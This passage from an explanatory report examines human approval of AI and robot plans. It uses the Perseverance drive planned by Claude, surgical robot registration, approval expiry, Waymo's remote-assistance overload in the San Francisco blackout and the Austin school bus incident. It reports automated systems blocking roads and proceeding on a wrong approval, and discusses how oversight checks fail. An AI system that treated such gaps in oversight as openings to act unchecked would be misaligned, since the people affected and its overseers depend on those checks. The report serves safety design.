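|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, almost as many participants trusted the flawed plans (86%) as the correct ones (87%). Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since the credit card plan usually worked. But the currency plan never worked, because it put two transactions into a single step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step.

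Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan slightly, and that task then succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. But edits made the three correct plans worse on average. Approving each action helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the assistant picked an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Success there rose from 6% to 23%, so most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

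GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and the participants were online workers with a few pence at stake. A technician who could get solvent on their hands may well read more carefully. On the other hand, a better planner's mistakes are likely to be rarer and harder to spot. Software could have caught the double transaction before anyone read the plan, and a robot builder should automate every check of that kind. The operator's attention can then go to what software can't check, such as whether the bottle in the picture has a cap. (Why careful people still miss such things is the subject of a later section.)

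### Perseverance: an AI-planned drive that engineers checked first

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Perseverance rover, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to generate waypoints for two drives on Mars, and engineers checked them before the rover moved. Waypoints are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, and human planners normally choose them. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

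On Mars, people have to check a rover's plan before sending it because they can't intervene afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so the engineers send a complete plan and see the results later.

JPL gave Claude high-resolution images from an orbiting camera, data on the slope of the terrain, and data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude did not see the images from the rover's cameras on the ground.

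The model identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. Finally, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for an earlier Mars mission.

The engineers checked the plan by running the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

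According to Anthropic, the drivers made minor changes to Claude's draft route. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, and the drivers split the route more precisely there. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. An earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The drivers also set the first stretch of the 10 December route themselves, using the rover's images of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. JPL's announcement describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", which fits Claude's draft better than the route the rover drove.

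Perseverance uses navigation software called AutoNav to plot its own course between waypoints. The rover photographs the terrain as it drives and builds a 3D map of hazards (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026). NASA JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing paths from moment to moment on 10 December. The software could choose only routes inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map, so the engineers approved the waypoints and boundaries and left the exact wheel tracks to the rover.

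The drivers improved the plan at the sand ripples because they had pictures that the planner lacked. A technician who sees only the store-room planner's own list of objects has no extra information to check the plan against, which is a strong reason to put a camera picture on the approval screen.

The rest of the arrangement won't work for most robots. The engineers could spend hours on a review because nobody was standing beside Perseverance waiting for it to move, whereas the technician may have a minute. JPL also has a detailed simulator of one particular rover and uses it every day, but a hospital is unlikely to have an equally exact model of a bench whose contents change by the hour, let alone of the liquid in an open bottle. And Mars has no bystanders who might step in front of the rover after the engineers finish their review.

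Two successful drives are too few to show how often such a review would catch a dangerous route. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend on route planning, so they could still save time even with a thorough check. In October 2026, however, NASA JPL still said that planners on Earth chose the waypoints.

### Bone-cutting robots and a plan that must stay aligned

Surgeons have approved robots' plans for years, and a patient can move after the approval. The planning software for the TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee operations, designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, then watches the monitor and the cutting tool while the robot mills the bone by itself.

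Few surgical robots have this much autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously, and four at level 2, where the robot can carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task. A prostate biopsy robot, a hair transplant robot and the TSolution One reached level 3 because they could also generate a strategy for the individual patient. None reached level 4 or 5.

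*Surgery 4.0* rates autonomous bone milling as level 4 on a different scale, although it describes the same division of work, with the surgeon validating the plan and then supervising. A buyer therefore can't tell from a level number whether the robot waits for approval. Lee and colleagues report that the robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by having the surgeon review and decide what they will do, but doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous ones. The FDA recognised machine learning features in only two of the 49 robots. The review therefore offers evidence about approving automated actions, and rather little about approving plans from AI. (In the EU, surgical robots with AI are due to come under Article 14 in August 2028.)

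A plan drawn on a model of a bone is useless until the robot knows where the real bone is. Surgeons establish this through a process called registration. For a knee robot that works from a CT scan, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the bone from the scan, and the surgeon settles the planned cuts on that model.
2. In the operating theatre, the surgeon fixes pins with markers into the thigh bone and the shin bone, so that the system can track both.
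3. The surgeon touches a set of points on each bone with a probe. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* gives 40 points per bone for one widely used robot.
4. The software calculates the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that best fit the touched points to the model. It can then convert any planned point *p* into a real position, *Rp + t*.
5. The surgeon tests the fit at checkpoints. In the technique that *Bone-Preserving Robotic Conversion of Medial UKA to TKA* describes, an error above 0.5 mm at any checkpoint means repeating the landmarks and checkpoints.

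The surgeon approves *p*, but where the blade goes also depends on *R* and *t*. Some robots build the model without a scan, using points and surfaces the surgeon traces during the operation. *Imageless Robot-assisted Lateral Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* warns that an inaccuracy at that stage can carry through the rest of the procedure.

The bone inevitably moves during a joint replacement, according to *Application of augmented reality and surgical robotic navigation*, so the system has to keep updating the bone's position. If the whole leg shifts, the markers shift with it and the planned cut follows the bone, so the approval is still valid. But if a pin holding a marker works loose, the marker moves while the bone stays still. The software then shifts the cut by mistake, and the monitor may still show the approved plan in place on the virtual bone. Surgeons therefore check that the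 pins are stable before they proceed.

In *Effects of knee center registration errors on reported alignment in robotic-assisted TKA*, Cheewasukanon, Jaruthien and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced registration errors in four cadavers. Moving a landmark on the thigh bone 5 mm changed the sideways angle of the knee by about 1 degree on average, and moving it 10 mm changed the angle by about 2.4 degrees. Four cadavers are a small sample, and a misplaced landmark is not quite the same as a loose pin, but with either error the robot can follow an approved plan exactly and still cut in the wrong place.

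The store-room robot could do the same with its gripper. If its wheeled base is turned one degree further than the software has recorded, a gripper reaching one metre out will miss by about 17 mm, enough to knock over a bottle. A fixed mark on the bench could serve as a checkpoint. Before each approved reach, the robot would locate the mark and stay still if it was not at the position recorded in the software.

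Registration also covers only the structures in the model. The Mako robot confines the cutting tool to a set window, but it recognises only bone, so *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* tells surgeons to watch the soft tissue in the wound as well as the screen.

### The approval covers only the commands that will run

The gate should store the approved commands and release only those. It can calculate a digital fingerprint of the command file at approval (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and check just before release that the file still produces the same code. The software should generate the operator's display from that file, since a separately written summary could describe a different movement.

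If the planner produces a new plan for any reason, the old approval should lapse. Storing the technician's instruction and running the planner again after approval would not be enough, because the new plan could differ from the approved one. Six participants in the *SHRIMP* study reported that similar instructions produced different plans, and some of the new plans failed where an earlier one had worked.

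Some commands do not exist yet when the robot requests approval. For example, the laboratory robot described earlier fills in the details of a grasp just before each skill runs. The software can work out the full movement before requesting approval, which gives the operator something exact to approve but may require a new request if the bottle shifts slightly. Alternatively, the operator can approve limits that every later command must meet, as the engineers did with the keep-in zones on Mars. For the bottle, the limits might specify the object, the shelf, a maximum speed and tilt, and a corridor for the arm. The gate then checks each command against these limits. This is more practical for a robot that adjusts its movement as it goes, but the screen has to show the whole corridor because the arm could go anywhere in it.

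### The approval expires

An operator can correctly approve an action that is no longer acceptable by the time the robot performs it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured it in five simulated software systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that a reference program initially judged acceptable were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

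Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

lifetime = distance from the safety limit ÷ recent average rate of change

An approval lasts longer if conditions are far from the limit and have been changing slowly. Setting the duration this way reduced the share of stale approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. Some of that reduction could come from blocking more actions, although average performance did not suffer in the one system where the researchers examined this closely.

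The formula works for gradual changes but is dangerous with people. Suppose the robot must not move its arm while anyone is within 1.2 metres of the bench, and the nearest colleague is 3 metres away, which leaves a margin of 1.8 metres. If the colleague has been moving at an average of 0.1 metres per second, the formula keeps the approval valid for 18 seconds. But someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the 1.8 metres in just over one second. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can happen faster than their estimate predicts. For people, a builder would have to use the fastest plausible approach speed instead of the recent average, and the approval would then expire almost as soon as the technician gave it.

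A time limit is still useful as an outer bound because it stops a robot that has been stuck behind a trolley for ten minutes from acting on an old approval. The clock should start when the camera takes the picture, as it does in the researchers' method, because if the technician studies the screen for 40 seconds, the picture is already 40 seconds old when the approval arrives.

### The robot rechecks the facts that matter

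People can change the scene before an approval times out, so the robot has to check the scene again immediately before it moves. If the check used the simplest rule and cancelled the approval after any change, a colleague straightening a box at the far end of the bench would trigger a new request.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) recommend that when an action by a software agent managing computer systems takes effect, the facts that decide whether it is acceptable should be checked at that moment. Suppose an agent is about to promote a copy of some data that has passed validation. A routine audit entry and a failed validation would both change the record's version number, but only the failed validation would make the promotion unsafe. A check that looks only for a new version number would treat both changes the same way.

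For the bottle, those facts might be:

- the same bottle is standing upright where the approved picture showed it, within a small tolerance;
- the arm's corridor and the place on the shelf are clear;
- the mark on the bench is where the software expects it;
- nobody is within reach of the arm.

The software should keep checking these facts until the gripper closes, because they can change in the few seconds the arm takes to get there. The check also needs new camera images and, ideally, a different sensor from the one used for the original plan, because it may otherwise repeat the original mistake.

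### A colleague steps up to the bench

Suppose the camera takes its picture and the technician approves the grasp 12 seconds later. One second later, a colleague steps up to the bench. The approval has not expired and the commands are unchanged, but the colleague is now within reach of the arm.

If the arm has not started, it stays folded. If it is already reaching with an empty gripper, it stops or draws back, whichever keeps it away from the colleague. In both cases, the separate safety equipment should stop the arm regardless of what the approval software does, because the recheck relies on the same kind of perception as the plan, and that perception can be wrong.

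The case is harder when the colleague leaves five seconds later and the bottle looks untouched. Zheng and colleagues' approach would let the old approval stand if every fact that matters still holds, but the robot can't check all of those facts. The colleague may have loosened the cap or poured something into the bottle, and a picture might not show either change. The robot should therefore cancel the approval and ask again with a new picture, even if everything on its list looks fine. For a sealed box, which didn't need approval, it can carry on once the colleague has gone.

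In a busy store room, this rule could cancel approvals all day. A builder could narrow it so that approval lapses only if someone's hand comes near the bottle. That would require a camera that tracks hands reliably, even when the colleague's back is in the way. The software should treat the bottle as touched whenever the camera loses sight of it.

If the colleague arrives after the gripper has closed, the robot should set the bottle down and request a new approval, as it would if the shelf were full. If the colleague's hands are below the bottle, the arm should first hold it still and level until the hands move away.

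## Staffing the approvals and handling the wait

When the store-room robot cancels an approval and requests a new one, the technician may be on the phone or busy with another robot. The new request joins a queue, and the robot has to do something while it waits. This is a nuisance with one robot and one technician, but a large fleet of waiting robots can block a city's streets, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

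### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. In a filing to the state regulator that licenses its passenger service, Waymo (2026) says the cars wait until a worker has dealt with the request.

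Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) calls such answers advice that the car can use or reject. But the car did not move until it received an answer, so the answers worked as a confirmation step.

Waymo noticed the first dark traffic signals around noon, and for several hours its cars crossed the affected intersections without much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the traffic jams. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

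By then the surge had lasted almost an hour. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo reports 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended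 with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which fits the city's figure of at least 63 retrievals.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo also blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests from its cars. A company should staff such a hotline separately so that requests from cars don't delay emergency calls.

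Overload is a better-supported explanation than the one in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off. Some cars may have lost their connection, but those cars could not have sent the flood of requests that Waymo describes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

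### How a short surge makes a long wait

A fleet needs few people to handle approvals as long as its machines send their requests at different times. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 machines, each machine sends one request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The 500 requests that arrive each hour take 15,000 seconds to answer, which keeps about 4 people busy.

The work requires 4.17 people on average, so with four the queue would slowly keep growing. Five could keep up on average, but some requests would still wait because they come in clumps. The Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, estimates how many would wait if requests arrive independently. The estimate is about 62% with five people and about 1% with ten. The company may still be tempted to cut a team of ten, since nearly six of them are idle on a normal day.

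Ten people can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If something pushes requests up to 3,000 an hour, the queue grows by 1,800 an hour, or 30 a minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The last column is the number of requests waiting divided by the 1,200 the team can answer in an hour. If the surge ends after 20 minutes and requests fall back to 500 an hour, the team can answer 700 requests an hour from the backlog and needs another 51 minutes to clear it.

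This calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because a machine that is already waiting sends no new requests. If each free machine sends three requests an hour, about 380 machines are waiting after 20 minutes, and the queue eventually levels off at 600, or 60% of the machines. It stops growing there because the 400 machines still working send only 1,200 requests an hour, which is exactly as many as the team can answer.

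Keeping up with 3,000 requests an hour would take at least 25 people, and could well take more, since answers may be slower in a crisis. At 45 seconds per answer, the ten people on duty would manage only 800 an hour. A company can call in extra staff, but within the first minute of the surge the newest request already faces a wait of a minute and a half, so what the machines do by themselves in those first minutes matters more than the extra staff.

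### How many people for how many cars

Outsiders still can't do this calculation for Waymo. On 9 January 2026, its representative declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published the number of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing on 2 March it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for the cars in operation, or when it would have more capacity.

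Waymo had already said on 17 February that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts the growing fleet at more than 4,000 but gives no new staffing figure.

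The 70 agents also serve every city where Waymo operates. In a reply to US Senator Edward Markey, published together with the one from the truck company Aurora (2026), Waymo says that a request goes only to an agent with the right certification, so well under 70 people may have been able to answer questions about dark signals. Waymo also says that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. This reduces the agents' workload on a normal day, but it doesn't help a car that has to wait for its answer.

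Calculating how many staff are needed also requires knowing how often requests arrive and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

A fixed ratio of people to machines is a poor substitute for these figures. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. In the example fleet, that ratio would mean 333 people, about 329 of them idle on a normal day. A hospital buying store-room robots would do better to ask the supplier how long a request waits in the worst hour of the year. The AI Act requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight but doesn't specify how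 many.

California requires self-driving car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2026 with the emergency provisions of the state's new rules, according to Digital Policy Alert. Emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and the companies' cars must then leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to The Robot Report. The 30-second limit doesn't apply when cars ask the company's own remote staff for help.

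The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August, after asking the company to describe its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that Waymo's cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission ruled this objection out of scope in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), because another state agency decides whether the cars can drive safely. The decision mentions incident response teams and messages to riders but contains no staffing figures.

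### When every machine asks at once

The estimate that only 1% of requests would wait holds only if requests arrive independently. A blackout can make hundreds of cars send requests within the same hour, so past averages are a poor guide to the load.

Store-room robots could have the same problem. Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 of them and lets them move sealed boxes they recognise without asking for approval. One morning a supplier delivers its goods in redesigned boxes, which the robots don't recognise, so they all request approval. A software update that makes the planner less certain would have a similar effect. So would the end of a network failure, if every robot then sent its saved requests. A builder can look for such causes by listing the reasons a robot might request approval and working out what could make each one apply to the whole fleet.

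When many requests share one cause, a person can often resolve them all with one answer. Staff at the hospital group could check the new box and add it to the list for all the robots. Similarly, at Waymo, a sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out.

The remaining requests need an order of priority. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected poor handling of the queue. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes inadequate systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests as an industry-wide problem that can make delays worse than a lack of staff alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If three cars are stuck in a line and the one at the back gets its answer first, it still can't move because the other two are in its way.

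For the store-room robots, the software should put requests from robots blocking a door or an escape route first, then those from robots holding up other robots, and last those from robots waiting out of the way beside a bench. It should delete a request once the robot no longer needs an answer, or staff will waste time on it when they are busiest. It also has to replace the picture on the screen before anyone answers, since the original may be half an hour old.

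A company can also reduce the number of machines in service that might send requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they are too busy, it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. Taking machines out of service costs money, but it reduces requests without dropping any checks. In San Francisco, Waymo took robotaxis out of service only after almost an hour.

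### What the robot does when no answer comes

Every confirmation step needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. There are several possible defaults:

| Default | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting on the spot | Beside a bench, arm folded | The robot blocks a road, a door or other robots |
| Go ahead | Actions that were harmless anyway | A dangerous action happens with nobody watching |
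| Move somewhere out of the way | Most mobile robots | The robot may need help to get there |
| Leave the task and do another | A bench with other work on it | The task stays undone |
| Ask a person nearby | Hospitals and factories | That person may lack the training or authority to decide |

Listed hazardous actions still need a person's approval after the time limit passes. The time limit should change only where the robot waits or what it works on meanwhile. If the technician hasn't answered after two minutes, the robot can fold its arm, clear the sealed boxes and come back to the bottle later. An approval that arrives after the robot has moved on no longer counts.

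The robot needs the same kind of default when it loses its connection. Aurora says the safety of its truck should not be affected if a remote specialist does not respond "for whatever reason". The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, without having to detect whether the network has failed or the staff are overloaded. Motional, another of the seven companies, also has its cars move to or stay in a safe position and stop if the connection drops while they are getting help.

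The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that such promises assume the vehicle can get off the road without remote guidance. The objection is fair because a machine usually requests help in a place it can't handle, and it may not be able to handle the way out either. Smith raises the related possibility that remote staff answer promptly but the car rejects every suggestion as unsafe and stays where it is, so someone has to go and move it.

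A robot should therefore have a way for people on the spot to move it, such as a switch that releases the brakes so that a porter can push it aside. But relying on them to move it shouldn't become the normal solution. Waymo lets first responders disengage its driving system and move a car, and says they requested this. But the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her crews were turning into the cars' "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

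### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping, the seemingly obvious response when a machine is unsure, worked badly in San Francisco and was frightening in the Chinese city of Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and says the suspected failure had triggered safety stops.

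A car that stops in a fast lane to wait for a human's answer puts its passengers in the same position as those stranded in Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. His emergency calls from the back seat kept cutting off. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. As far as anyone has reported, the Wuhan incident did not involve a confirmation step.

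When a self-driving vehicle can't continue, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the industry's definition. On the industry's scale of driving automation, level 4 is for cars that can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. Smith says a car should arguably count as level 3 instead if it pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, while it waits for remote help. Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous, so it would probably not welcome the lower level.

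Whether a stopped machine is in a safe state depends partly on how long it waits and how many others have stopped nearby. A car that pauses at a dark junction for ten seconds behaves much like a careful driver, but after ten minutes it is an obstacle, and six such cars can close the junction. Article 14's requirement that a stopped system come to rest in a safe state would mean little if designers considered only one machine stopped for a few seconds.

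The store-room robot is slow and has no passengers, but it can also stop in the wrong place. It could block a fire exit, or stand in a doorway and delay a bed on its way to surgery. Even if it stops somewhere harmless, its battery could run out while it waits. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars caught in gridlock on 4 July 2026 stayed there until their batteries ran out. A waiting robot should therefore head for its charger while it still has enough power to get there.

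Builders can avoid many of these problems by having the machine ask earlier. A car could send its question about a dark junction from the previous block, where it can still pull over or take another route. The store-room robot can ask about the bottle before it leaves its charger, provided a camera in the room already shows the bench. An early approval is more likely to be out of date by the time the robot arrives, so the robot may have to ask again. An occasional second request is still better than having the robot wait in a corridor.

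### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that the company can now send instructions to the fleet during a regionwide outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

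There is a good argument for this, because part of what the remote worker confirms is that the signal really is dark and that the car hasn't misread it. If half the district has no power, the car is very probably right, and the outage report can replace that part of the check for every car at once. A single dark signal on an ordinary day is more likely to be a misreading, so the check can stay in that case.

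However, the outage report doesn't show whether the junction is safe to cross. On 20 December, police officers were directing traffic at some intersections, and a person watching through the car's cameras might understand a gesture that the software misreads. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that the software can cross safely without human approval, because they presumably include crossings that a remote worker had approved.

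The figure that would settle it is how often the worker stops a crossing that would have gone wrong. Suppose workers do so once in every 1,000 requests. In a surge of 3,000 requests an hour, dropping the check would then allow three bad crossings an hour, which is a lot to accept in exchange for moving traffic. If they do so once in 100,000 requests, it would allow one bad crossing in about 33 hours of surge, and the blocked ambulance is clearly the greater danger. Waymo treats the share of answers that change a car's plan as confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth. (Remote staff also sometimes approve things they shouldn't, which lowers the value of the check.)

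Experts disagree about how much robotaxis should rely on people. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo says it has done some of both. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company told the city it had improved its ability to add staff in a crisis but gave no numbers.

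Cars should probably ask for confirmation less often at dark traffic signals, because they have a simple traffic rule to follow, they keep watching for other road users as they cross, and a long wait is itself harmful. This reasoning doesn't apply to the open bottle, because the robot has no simple rule for identifying its contents and the bottle can stand on the bench all afternoon without hurting anyone. If a surge makes the queue too long, the hospital's robots should leave the bottles alone and carry on with the boxes they recognise, even though some benches will still be cluttered in the evening.

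## Why people approve the wrong thing, and what reduces it

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Experiments suggest that people make mistakes like this because they rely on the machine's proposal, miss rare errors and get into the habit of approving, and that haste or a poor view can make matters worse. The most promising remedies make proposals easier to check and require more evidence for moving than for waiting.

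### The school bus in Austin

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It gives this sequence:

1. At about 7:55 am, in clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
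2. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same.

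There was no crash. Texas law required all six vehicles to stop and stay stopped, and the Waymo car did so until one wrong word allowed it to proceed.

Waymo maintains that its cars can reject such answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey heard similar assurances from all seven companies it questioned, and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. A car can probably reject a bad path quite reliably, because its own sensors show the cyclist in the way. A wrong answer about what the car is looking at is much harder to reject, because the car asked when it was unsure. The store-room robot would have the same difficulty if it asked whether a bottle was closed.

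### What is known so far

The order of events is based partly on video, and the NTSB has reported the wording of the question and the answer. But it calls these findings preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. It has not established what the agent could see, how long they looked or why they answered "No". Four vehicles had driven past the bus by then, which might have made its signals look inactive, but nobody has shown that the agent saw those vehicles.

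The agent's mistake seems unlikely to stem from a missing US driving licence or outdated information from a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asks about. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus stood still with its arms out throughout.

An earlier software fault had a similar result. Some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again because the software concluded that they were blocking the bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo had fixed the fault in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident in Austin. In Austin the car moved after the agent replied, so the old fault is not the obvious explanation.

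On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known violations had happened after the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Neither article gives the number of incidents that involved a remote agent's answer, so the Austin case could be one of many or a rare exception.

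The NTSB's final report may still be months away. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated 12 to 14 months from January 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says it could take up to 24 months and notes that the agency's recommendations are not binding.

### Leaning on the machine's proposal

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A technician commits an error of commission by approving a plan to lift an "empty" bottle that is visibly full, and an error of omission by overlooking a puddle on the bench because the robot raised no alarm.

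Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured errors of omission in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without an aid noticed 97%.

Experts also follow wrong advice, though less often than inexperienced people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

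The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval screens also make rejecting a plan more work than approving it, because approval takes one tap and rejection requires filling in a form. The technician should be able to reject a plan with one tap and explain later, if at all.

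However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public both refused correct AI advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants identified something themselves before receiving the advice and could then change their answer, whereas an operator at a confirmation step usually sees the robot's proposal first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

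### Missing errors because they are rare

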